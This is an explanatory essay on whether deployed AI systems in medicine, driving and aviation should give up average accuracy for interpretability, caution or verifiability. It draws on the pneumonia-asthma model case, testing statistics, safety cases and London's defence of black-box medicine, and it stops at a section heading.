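# Accepting Lower Average Performance for Safety in Deployed AI Systems

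## What is given up and what is gained

Developers of an AI system that can injure or kill people may choose a version that scores lower on tests because people can understand how it works, because it acts more cautiously, or because engineers can prove that it will never do certain things. They face this choice in medicine, driving, machine vision and language models. Supporters consider the trade-off ordinary engineering prudence. Critics answer that a less accurate system also hurts people, and that those people are harder to identify.

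### The pneumonia models

In a much-cited case from the mid-1990s, an American research project set out to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to the hospital and which to send home. Home treatment costs far less, and for low-risk patients it is also safer, because hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system. The project needed a model that would use what a doctor knows when a patient arrives to estimate the patient's chance of dying.

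*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. Each record held 46 findings, such as age, breathing rate, blood chemistry and chest X-ray results. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

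The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which pass the findings through layers of simple units and adjust the connections between them during training. Such a network is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Logistic regression is simple enough for a person to follow, which makes it an interpretable model. It gives each finding a weight, adds up the weights that apply to the patient and turns the sum into a probability.

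*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) looks back on the project two decades later. It reports performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. On the 14,199 patients, logistic regression scored 0.843 and the networks scored about 0.02 higher. The gap was much wider on a second set of patients, where the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

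The problem came to light in a different model, one that learns if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This pattern did exist in the records, because doctors usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using the pattern to decide whom to send home would deny patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

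Nobody had seen the rule inside the neural networks, but the team inferred that it must be there because the networks had learned from the same kind of data. Logistic regression had certainly learned the rule, but the team could easily fix that by changing the weight on asthma from negative to positive, or to zero. The networks could also be repaired, for instance by retraining them without the asthma finding, but the team worried about faults it did not know about. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. Because the team had no way to look for such patterns in the networks, it ruled the networks out for a trial on patients and went forward only with interpretable models such as logistic regression.

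Later work supports the inference about the networks. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, reanalysed the same records and found that a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, and a history of chest pain with more than 30% lower odds. The asthma result held for every class of model they used. They found similar patterns in recent intensive-care data, where patients with severely raised blood sodium die less often than those with mildly raised sodium, apparently because doctors treat the severe cases more aggressively. Intensive care may not explain the whole asthma effect, though. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* (2021) covered only critically ill people with severe sepsis, and stable asthma was still associated with a lower risk of death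 within 28 days (hazard ratio 0.65).

The team gave up less performance than the wider of the two gaps suggests. The figures of 0.86 and 0.77 match results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which reports on models trained on 1,601 patients and tested on 686. Those models predicted "dire outcomes", which include deaths, severe complications and some admissions to intensive care. Logistic regression's 0.77 was oddly low, given that it had scored 0.829 with half as many training patients, and the researchers suspected their method of selecting its variables. A rule learner scored 0.851 and a simple Bayesian model 0.854, both close to the best network's 0.863.

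The 1997 comparison also measured the share of patients who die among those a model expects to survive, which is closer to the decision doctors face. When the models picked out roughly the safest 30% of patients, all eight had error rates below 1.5%, and they stayed within one percentage point of each other across the range examined. A one-point difference is large relative to error rates this low, but the researchers calculated that they would need a far larger test to tell most of the models apart. According to Caruana's 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a newer kind of interpretable model performed as well as the best of the old networks on the pneumonia data.

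### The terms

*Average performance* means how well a system does across all the cases in a test or a period of use. Accuracy, the share of cases the system gets right, is one measure of it, and AUC is another. A system with a good average can still fail very badly in individual cases. The textbook chapter *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson: thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A cheap release valve may protect people better than thicker walls.

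*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system will stay within stated limits of harm. Engineers often present it in an assurance case, a document that breaks a large claim ("this device is acceptably safe") into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The pneumonia team had plenty of evidence about the networks' average performance but very little assurance that the networks would stay within such limits.

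Three properties of a system can contribute to assurance. *Predictability* is how well users, bystanders or engineers can tell in advance what the system will do, including when it will fail. *Conservatism* means choosing the more cautious output or action when in doubt, which makes the system somewhat less useful. *Verifiability* is how far people can prove a stated property of the system or check it exhaustively, rather than only testing a sample of cases. A proof covers only the stated property, and *Safety* warns that wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings can still lead to an accident.

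A system can have one of these properties without the others. A logistic regression with its original asthma weight is predictable because anyone can read the weight, but it is dangerous for asthmatic patients. A rule that admits everyone with pneumonia is predictable, conservative and trivial to verify, but it doesn't help a doctor.

### Four ways of giving up performance

Developers trade away average performance by using a simpler model, training for the worst case, letting the system decline cases, or narrowing the conditions in which it may operate. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, matches the first three to older engineering practice.

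Choosing a simpler model is like filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen, because the designer removes the hazard instead of having to control it. A complex model may gain accuracy by relying on quirks in its training data, and it fails when those quirks disappear. People who can read the model can find such quirks and delete them. Varshney accepts that deleting them may lower accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data, where the quirks still improve predictions.

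Training for the worst case corresponds to the safety margin on a bridge. Write θ for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the expected loss of model h under those conditions, and R\*(θ) for the lowest loss that any model could reach if θ were known. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data to hand. The robust version picks the model that minimises

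max over θ of [ R(h, θ) − R\*(θ) ],

its largest shortfall from the best possible. Suppose one model falls short by 1 unit in ordinary conditions and by 20 in unusual ones, while another falls short by 4 and by 6. If unusual conditions make up a tenth of cases, the first model averages 2.9 and the second 4.2. Robust training still selects the second, because its worst figure is 6. Varshney's argument for doing this in medicine is that a model may see only a handful of patients, too few for good and bad luck to even out.

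A system *abstains* when it passes a case to a person or another system instead of deciding it. Abstention works like an electrical fuse, which fails harmlessly. It reduces *coverage*, the share of cases the system decides itself. Whether to abstain on a given case depends on how the expected harm of a wrong answer compares with the burden of handing the case over.

Narrowing the conditions of use excludes whole classes of cases in advance. *Safety* lists operation outside the specified scenario among the common ways accidents happen even when every component works as designed. The pneumonia researchers set this kind of limit when they left out patients with AIDS or a known HIV infection, whose pneumonia has different causes and outcomes. A model built on the remaining patients gives no basis for decisions about the excluded ones, so a hospital that respects the limit must care for those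 patients without the model's help.

### Errors that cost different amounts

All four methods can lower a system's score, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, though in most dangerous settings some are far worse than others.

In a hypothetical example, two systems screen the same 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. System A misses 40 of the ill patients and raises 60 false alarms, while System B misses 5 and raises 495. A false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a missed illness as 100.

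| | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 60 | 99% | 40 × 100 + 60 = 4,060 |
| System B | 5 | 495 | 95% | 5 × 100 + 495 = 995 |

System B makes five times as many mistakes as System A but causes about a quarter of the harm. Accuracy is an especially poor guide here because illness is rare. A system that labeled all 10,000 patients healthy would be 99% accurate, the same as System A, but it would miss every ill patient and cause 10,000 units of harm.

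Which system is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, though a rough estimate is usually enough to decide. Moving from A to B saves 35 missed patients and adds 435 false alarms, so B is better if a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. Below that ratio, A is better and B's extra caution does more harm than good. Half of the people System A flags are ill, compared with about one in six for System B, and the rest go through unnecessary worry and further tests.

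The pneumonia project showed the same trade-off. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) trained rule-based models using data from the 14,199 patients, varying the penalty for labelling a patient who died as low-risk relative to the penalty for labelling a survivor as high-risk. With equal penalties, the model was 89.9% accurate on the test patients, compared with 89.6% for calling everyone low-risk, and it labelled 422 of the 451 who died as low-risk. When labelling a patient who died as low-risk was penalised 30 times as heavily as the opposite error, accuracy fell to 44.6% and the number of deaths labelled low-risk fell to 15.

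The clinicians on the project wanted a model whose "low-risk" patients had a death rate of about 1%, and the 44.6% model met that standard. It marked 35% of patients as low-risk, while the more accurate model marked 99%. Based on the study's figures, the cautious model is better if one death among "low-risk" patients is considered worse than wrongly marking about six survivors as high-risk.

More recent evaluations state their weights explicitly. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) tests how well language models sort patients in Nigerian primary care into three groups: treat here, refer today, and refer now. A model gets 20 penalty points for treating an emergency locally. If the patient could have been treated locally, it gets 1 point for a same-day referral and 3 for an emergency referral, because needless emergency referrals overwhelm the larger hospitals. The benchmark averages these penalties over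 all cases and counts a model as fit for deployment if the average is below 1.5.

Somebody has to choose such numbers, because the data don't determine them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be accurate. The paper's main example is detecting melanoma, a skin cancer. A developer who reports plain accuracy has also chosen to weigh a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, which few doctors or patients would accept.

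### Apparent and real trade-offs

The choice between Systems A and B is an *apparent trade-off*. Accuracy was the wrong measure, because B scores worse but does less expected harm. Once people agree on how harmful each type of error is, nobody who cares about average outcomes has a reason to prefer A. B can often be the same model as A. If the model outputs a probability, its users can lower the threshold for raising an alarm, which leads to fewer misses and more false alarms.

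In a *real trade-off*, the better-assured system is expected to do more harm than the alternative, on the best estimate available and with harms weighted correctly. People may still prefer it, either because they do not trust the estimate or because the alternative's worst cases are worse. Varshney's definition of safety allows for both reasons. It covers harms severe enough to matter in human terms, and it calls for reducing both risk, meaning the expected harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance of the probabilities. Training a model to minimise average loss addresses only risk.

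Extending the screening example shows how the two kinds of trade-off differ. Suppose System B's makers understand it well, while a rival, System C, is a black box that causes only 800 units of harm on the same 10,000 patients. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that C has a hidden fault like the asthma rule, which would add 5,000 units in use. C's expected harm is 800 + 0.02 × 5,000 = 900 units, still below B's 995. Choosing B therefore means accepting 95 units of extra expected harm.

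Two arguments could justify that. One is that the 2% is little more than a guess, and C loses its advantage once the chance of a fault passes 3.9%. The other is that an outcome of 5,800 units is bad enough to deserve more weight than its probability gives it. This is a concern about *tail risk*, the risk of rare outcomes far worse than the average. Varshney notes that some decision theorists reject the first argument because they hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty. On their view, the makers should choose their best estimate of the probability and calculate expected harm from it. If that estimate were 10%, C's expected harm would be 1,300 units, which is more than B's, so choosing B would involve no trade-off.

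The pneumonia decision contained both kinds, and the asthma rule belongs to the apparent kind. The rule correctly forecast who would die under the hospitals' usual care, which raised the model's AUC. But the doctors needed to know who could safely go home, and a high AUC was the wrong evidence for that. Performance figures collected after release may not expose such a mismatch. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) proves that decisions informed by a model can harm a group of patients while the model's predictions continue to separate good outcomes from bad ones. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from people whom a model marks as likely to die, the deaths that follow count as correct predictions.

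The choice was a real trade-off because there were faults the team could not look for. After a repair for asthma, a network might well have been the better tool on the best estimate, and the possible benefit was large. In 2005, Cooper and colleagues estimated what their best network could do for pneumonia patients in American emergency departments. It recommended admitting 42.6% of the test patients, while doctors had admitted 59.2%. Five of the 394 patients it would have sent home had a dire outcome, as did five of the 280 doctors sent home. The researchers calculated that the difference in admissions would save about $1.5 billion a year nationwide, in 1994 dollars. Those savings are relative to doctors' practice, and an interpretable model might have achieved much of them.

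The estimate also assumes that the 132 of those 394 patients whom doctors had treated in hospital would have done equally well at home. Cooper and colleagues stated this assumption openly and thought it reasonable for patients at such low predicted risk. The asthma rule puts it in doubt. Asthmatic patients had low recorded risk partly because they were treated in hospital, and no one could inspect the network to find out how many other patients were like them.

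## The case for putting assurance before average performance

Engineers who build aircraft controls, railway signals and reactor shutdown systems have long held that a good test record does not justify trusting a system with people's lives. Industries that work this way can be extremely safe. According to the U.S. National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), someone who took a commercial jet flight every day at 2022 risk levels would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

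The engineers argue that tests sample only the conditions somebody thought of, that rare disasters barely change an average, and that testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is extremely low. They conclude that confidence must come largely from how a system is built, and that some of the best-scoring designs give little reason for it.

### What tests leave out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in. The same operating system may run well at one site and badly at another. Test results predict performance in use only if the test inputs are statistically similar to the inputs the system will receive.

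Engineers can assure the safety of physical structures more easily than that of software. If a beam holds ten tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it will hold nine, and can add a margin by making it thicker. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. A correct output for one input therefore does not guarantee a correct output for a similar input, and engineers have no obvious way to build in a margin.

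Machine learning creates further gaps. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied heavily on snow in the background. A test set with the same pattern would not reveal this fault. The Academies also report that medical imaging systems often do worse when moved from a university hospital to one with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. This is partly because training that minimises total error tends to lower accuracy on rare cases to raise it on common ones, so errors increase if the rare cases become common.

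Averages also hide rare cases. Suppose one vision system for factory robots mislabels 5% of objects, but never in a way that endangers anyone. A second system mislabels only 3%, but once in 100,000 cases it mistakes a worker for an object to be moved. Those mistakes add only 0.001 percentage points to its error rate, and a test of 10,000 cases has about a 10% chance of including one. The developers would probably see only that the second system is two points better. Weighting errors by the harm they do would not help if the test contained no dangerous errors.

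### How many clean trials it takes

A short calculation shows how much a clean test record can prove. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p on every trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

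The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore roughly 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would then take about 4.7 million trials. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, and a million video frames from one afternoon's drive are far from independent.

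Modest targets are easy to check. The pneumonia researchers had thousands of test patients, enough to check the 1% death rate that their clinicians wanted among "low-risk" patients. But testing more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the asthma problem.

Road deaths are much rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to driverless cars. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

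Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If they were 20% safer, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Detecting a 5% improvement would require 215 billion miles. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Driverless fleets have since driven much further, but largely in public service, so much of the evidence came after release. Less severe outcomes are easier to measure, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

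Aviation sets stricter targets. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini show why regulators want a target close to this. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

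Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that make few decisions. If a system handles one input a day and testers can run each trial in a tenth of a second, they could check it against the same target in about 1.3 years. But testers also need the correct answer for every trial, and finding it often takes much longer than running the trial. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubt then is whether the simulation and the method of marking answers right or wrong can be trusted.

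After any change to the system, earlier trials keep their value only if engineers have separate grounds for believing that the change did no harm. When a test exposes a fault, engineers repair it, but the repair may introduce a worse one. The only apparent way to rule that out by testing is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini report that in tests of a command and control system, the average time between failures rose 3.6-fold while the total testing time rose almost 12-fold. In another set of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

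The restart is especially awkward for machine learning because retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input. The National Academies want systems that work in changing surroundings to keep collecting unfamiliar cases and retraining on them. A driverless car needs this retraining to recognise new kinds of vehicle, but each update weakens the evidence from the miles driven before it.

### Confidence from structure

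Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean test should lead someone to believe if that person began with no opinion about the system. After t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours and only about a 0.1% chance that the system will run for another million without one. To have even odds of a million failure-free hours after such a test, people must have believed in roughly those odds before it began, so most of their confidence has to come from something other than the test.

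Other kinds of evidence also have limits. One kind is the record of the development method. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in ten projects out of ten, a person with no prior opinion should still put the chance that the eleventh will fall short at 1 in 12, which is far too high for an aircraft. Another kind is redundancy, where separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. In experiments this improved reliability, but by much less than if the versions had failed independently, because inputs that are difficult for one team's program are often difficult for the others.

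Simple designs and small changes to trusted designs provide another kind of assurance, because they leave fewer places for mistakes and make the system easier to understand. Both reduce performance. Some spacecraft carry old computers with slow processors and little memory, partly because certifying newer parts takes so long. Engineers can also prove mathematically that some properties of a design hold for every possible input.

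Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend favouring designs that let engineers collect better evidence, with both testing and proof in mind from the start. Large neural networks do badly by this standard. Engineers cannot read their internal workings to find gaps, training examples take the place of a written specification, and most proof methods do not scale to them. An engineer who follows the recommendation may therefore reject the highest-scoring model.

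### When average error is a good enough guide

Few people would apply this reasoning to a system that recommends films. Varshney separates uses of machine learning where minimising average error is enough from those where it is not.

In what he calls Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, mistakes can seriously harm people. Developers are often unsure whether their training data match the cases the system will face, and the system may make only a few predictions. Type B applications include choosing the compression level of streamed video and picking the top story on a news site. Their mistakes do little harm, and developers can train on billions of examples and run large experiments on live users. Minimising average error is enough for Type B applications, but Type A applications also need measures that reduce the uncertainty.

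Driving shows a weakness in this division. A driverless fleet makes an enormous number of decisions and can learn from most of them, as in Type B, but its mistakes can kill, as in Type A. Luck evens out over millions of journeys, so average performance matters more for a fleet than for a diagnostic tool that a clinic uses on a handful of patients.

For Type A, Varshney borrows four strategies from safety engineering. Three correspond to the simpler models (*inherently safe design*), training for the worst case (*safety reserves*) and abstention (*safe fail*) already described. Inherently safe design also means leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome. Safety reserves also include limits on how much more risk a model may impose on a protected group than on everyone else.

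Varshney's other strategy is *procedural safeguards*, which lie outside the system's core function. They include audits, warnings, interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes when setting up a model, and the release of code and data for public inspection. These safeguards need not reduce accuracy, but their value depends on people carrying them out properly. Varshney notes that open code is of limited use without the data, which also determine how a model behaves.

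### Average-case and worst-case cultures

The National Academies present the choice partly as a clash between machine learning and safety engineering. An error rate of 5% is considered excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but safety engineers expect critical subsystems to have failure rates below one in a billion. The committee considers that gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because ImageNet errors are measured per image and aviation failures per hour of operation, and a car that misreads one video frame may correct itself on the next. The gap is still many orders of magnitude wide.

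*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes committee member Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average-case accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where the danger is greatest. The committee's chair, George Pappas, adds that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate until it is safe enough, whereas machine learning researchers try to build models that work everywhere.

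The committee wants to reconcile the two cultures and does not propose keeping machine learning out of dangerous work. In one approach it describes, developers list all the situations a system may meet, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing. They then set an accuracy target for each situation and penalise errors more heavily where they would do more harm. A separate team tests the system in each situation, using its own data. This prevents training from improving accuracy in common situations by allowing more errors in rare ones, but it may lower the overall score.

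The committee also expects systems to act cautiously when unsure. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and look again. If the object is unfamiliar and might move, the car should leave it plenty of room. This works only if the car recognises that the object is unfamiliar. Developers can test this only with objects that are unfamiliar to the car but known to them, and the National Academies acknowledge that nobody can check before release whether those objects represent the unfamiliar ones the car will meet later.

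### Safety cases

Engineers combine their evidence in a *safety case*, an assurance case that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its three parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A *claim* is a statement that is either true or false. *Evidence* consists of test results, proofs, field records and other established facts. An *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. The claims must be explicit because, as the National Research Council wrote in *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), "No system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions."

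The main claim in the safety case for a hypothetical warehouse robot is that it will not run into a worker. Engineers divide this into smaller claims: the robot detects any person within one metre, it reacts within half a second, and its brakes slow it by two metres per second every second. At 1 metre per second, the robot travels 0.5 metres while reacting and 0.25 metres while braking, so it stops within the metre. At 3 metres per second, it needs 3.75 metres. If the engineers have good evidence about the sensor only up to one metre, they can complete the safety case for the slow robot but not for the fast one. The fast robot would move more goods and might never hit anyone, but choosing the slow one gives the engineers a safety argument that other people can check.

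Safety cases of this kind work best when engineers know in advance what a system is supposed to do and how its parts behave. Lee and colleagues explain why many AI systems do not meet these conditions. Developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer, so evaluators may be able to show only that a system is no worse than what it replaces. When a company builds a product on another firm's model, that model may change without notice. Developers can still write a safety case, but they have to keep updating it and rely more on statistical evidence and comparison than on deduction from a design.

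### What engineers can prove about frontier models

The limits are clearest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities on which scientists from universities, AI companies and government bodies broadly agreed. It notes that *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to check a system, gives a complete guarantee as long as the stated assumptions hold. It also concludes that the methods available in 2025 could not provide strong assurance about how frontier models behave.

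Size is one obstacle to proving that an AI system is safe, and another is that engineers must state a property mathematically before they can prove it. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, explains that properties involving meaning usually can't be stated this way. Nobody has a formula for "this answer would not mislead a patient", and even "this picture contains a car" is hard to define in terms of pixels. Statistical methods avoid some of these difficulties but give only probabilistic guarantees.

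Researchers can prove narrower properties of some smaller networks, for example that changing an image by less than a certain amount will not alter its label, although making such proofs possible tends to reduce accuracy. Alur and colleagues point out that the disturbances studied in this work are often artificial. Real disturbances to outdoor camera images include rain, fog and objects that people have altered.

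Researchers can prove more about the systems around a frontier model than about the model itself. Song and colleagues list proofs about code that an AI system writes, the software that connects a model to other tools, and the measures that contain it. Researchers are also trying to turn some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that they can verify. Song and colleagues compare this with a physicist who could write a program for a rocket-steering method she has discovered but not for the way she recognises her mother. The verified code would have only part of the model's abilities.

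Lee and colleagues' 2026 paper gives no reason to think that proof has since overcome these limits. Lee and colleagues list formal methods among seven kinds of evidence for a safety case, alongside tests, expert judgement and field data, but they still hold that arguments based on understanding each component cannot fully apply to large neural networks. A strict assurance-first policy would therefore bar frontier models from decisions that could kill people, or let them act only within limits enforced by a simpler, verified system.

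### Objections and replies

Some critics argue that a proof guarantees less than it seems to, because it applies to a mathematical description of the machine rather than the machine itself. A proof that a car always keeps its stopping distance might assume dry roads and accurate sensors, so it would offer no protection on ice. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and add that proofs can contain mistakes. Someone who learns that a proof was wrong still does not know how often the system fails.

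Engineers reply that a proof at least makes its assumptions explicit, so they can restrict the system to places where the assumptions hold and monitor whether they still do. This helps most when the monitoring is simple. A thermometer can warn of possible ice, but a monitor that uses machine learning to recognise fog will make errors of its own. The reply would also be stronger with data on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such data.

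Critics can also question whether conventional engineering provides the assurance it promises. The same statistics apply to ordinary software, so nobody can show by testing alone that an aircraft's control program fails less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini harshly criticized the aviation software standard of the time. They described it as certifying software by another, insufficient method, on the grounds that nobody could demonstrate the required failure rate. They found little hard evidence that the practices recommended in such standards make software more reliable. Varshney distinguishes *nominal* safety, which means meeting the rules, from *substantive* safety, which is how a system performs over the long term. Aviation's accident record is strong evidence of substantive safety, but it reflects pilots, maintenance and air traffic control as well as software.

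Littlewood and Strigini reject any single numerical limit on what engineers can show, because that depends on the system and the available evidence. The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, whereas air traffic control involves a vast network of interacting programs. Engineers can therefore justify much stronger claims about the reactor software. This supports preferring simple designs, but it also means that engineers should claim less confidence than certificates often imply.

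A more practical objection is that a simple, well-understood system can be predictably bad. Engineers answer that assurance requires more than predictability. A safety case has to show that harm stays below a tolerable level, and a system that reliably harms people would fail. People can also correct or work around a fault they know about, as the pneumonia team could with the asthma weight in its logistic regression.

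That answer does not help when existing practice is dangerous and the better alternative is hard to assure. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that human surgeons fail often enough for even a moderately dependable surgical robot to reduce risk. Kalra and Paddock make a similar point about cars in the United States, where human driving kills about 32,000 people a year. If a test wrongly fails to show that driverless cars are safer, people will keep dying in crashes that those cars would have avoided.

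For such cases, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society could set a less demanding requirement, at least early in a system's life, and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. They object to stretching technical evidence to make the system appear to meet a stricter standard. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain however much developers test, so they recommend pilot studies before widespread use and regulations that officials revise as evidence comes in.

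## The case for using whatever performs best on average

A hospital that picks the less accurate of two diagnostic systems should expect to misdiagnose more patients. Some writers therefore want developers to measure each system's performance, use the best one, and give up accuracy only for a demonstrated benefit. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Two years earlier, researchers at RAND had tried to estimate how many lives a similar policy would save on American roads.

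### Medicine without explanations

London argues that medicine has never met the standard of explanation set by structural engineering, where the theory of loads and materials is nearly complete and an engineer can explain why a bridge will stand. People tend to expect the same of doctors, and so they distrust a neural network that cannot give reasons. Yet doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors also often go beyond what trials have tested when they adjust a treatment for a patient's age or other illnesses, and nobody can inspect the associations behind those judgements.

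Plausible explanations have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. High-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for end-stage breast cancer was also based on a mistaken theory. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people developed more cancer and died more often than the control group.

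London concludes that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, careful testing of results is better evidence than an explanation. Software has an advantage over human experts here because researchers can readily measure its errors and reduce them step by step. In his best-known line, London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice", because choosing a less accurate system leads to missed diseases and needless further tests.

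London objects to a less accurate model only when there is no concrete assurance that other benefits to patients will offset the lost accuracy. A hospital that could show such benefits, for instance that its doctors catch more of the simple model's mistakes, would have a good reason to use the simple model. Whoever wants the simpler model therefore has to justify it, whereas safety engineers expect that justification from anyone who wants to use a system that nobody can inspect.

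He also doubts that "interpretable" has a clear enough meaning to base much on. If a system only has to rationalise its decisions afterwards, people and neural networks both qualify. If a person must be able to step through every calculation, neural networks fail, but so do large linear models, long lists of rules and most human decisions.

### Another reading of the asthma rule

London argues that the asthma rule in the pneumonia project correctly described patients' risk under the usual care, and that a hospital could use such a model to find patients whom that care serves badly. The model could not predict whether any patient, asthmatic or not, would be safe without that care, because treatment had affected every outcome in the records. London also argues that even a simple model would have learned from full treatment data that asthma is dangerous without intensive care.

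His remedy is to work out which decisions the data can support, test the system on those decisions and restrict it to them. He thinks readable models can make matters worse, because people who see a plausible weight may mistake an association for a cause and act on it.

This diagnosis is convincing, but it came after the team found the fault by reading a rule. A trial in which the network alone decided who went home might also have revealed the fault, but only by sending home asthmatic patients who needed care. Reading a model can reveal some dangers before anyone is exposed to them, the kind of offsetting benefit London's condition allows for.

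### The black-box surgeon

In a 2020 tweet, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a cancer patient choosing between a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80%, and asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Among 1,000 patients, the human surgeon would fail to cure 200 and the AI surgeon 100. A ban would therefore mean 100 fewer cures, and it is hard to see how an explanation could be worth that much to the patients.

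The example gives both cure rates, but a hospital would have to measure them. This is feasible for a difference this large, since by the standard sample-size formula, about 200 patients per surgeon would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Rare failures are harder to rule out. Even if the AI surgeon never made a particular fatal mistake in 200 operations, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 1.5%.

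The cure rate must also hold where the patient is having the operation. Suppose there is a probability q that the AI surgeon's rate at this hospital is only 60%, because the patients or equipment differ from those in the trial. Its expected cure rate is then

0.9 − 0.3q,

which stays above the human surgeon's 80% as long as q is below one third. A patient can have serious doubts and still do better, on average, with the machine. But a drop of this kind is a real possibility, as the National Academies' examples from medical imaging show.

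London's own proposals address much of this problem. He wants developers to test a system on several data sets that reflect different settings and to find the conditions in which it becomes inaccurate. He wants regulators to specify its permitted uses, much as they specify which illnesses a drug may treat. He also asks for audits after release and for trials that compare the system with standard care on outcomes important to patients, since an accurate prediction may not make anyone healthier. A developer who did all this would have much of the evidence for a safety case. The remaining disagreement is about failures too rare for trials to detect. For these, safety engineers want to know how the system works, but London offers only more testing.

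### What waiting costs on the roads

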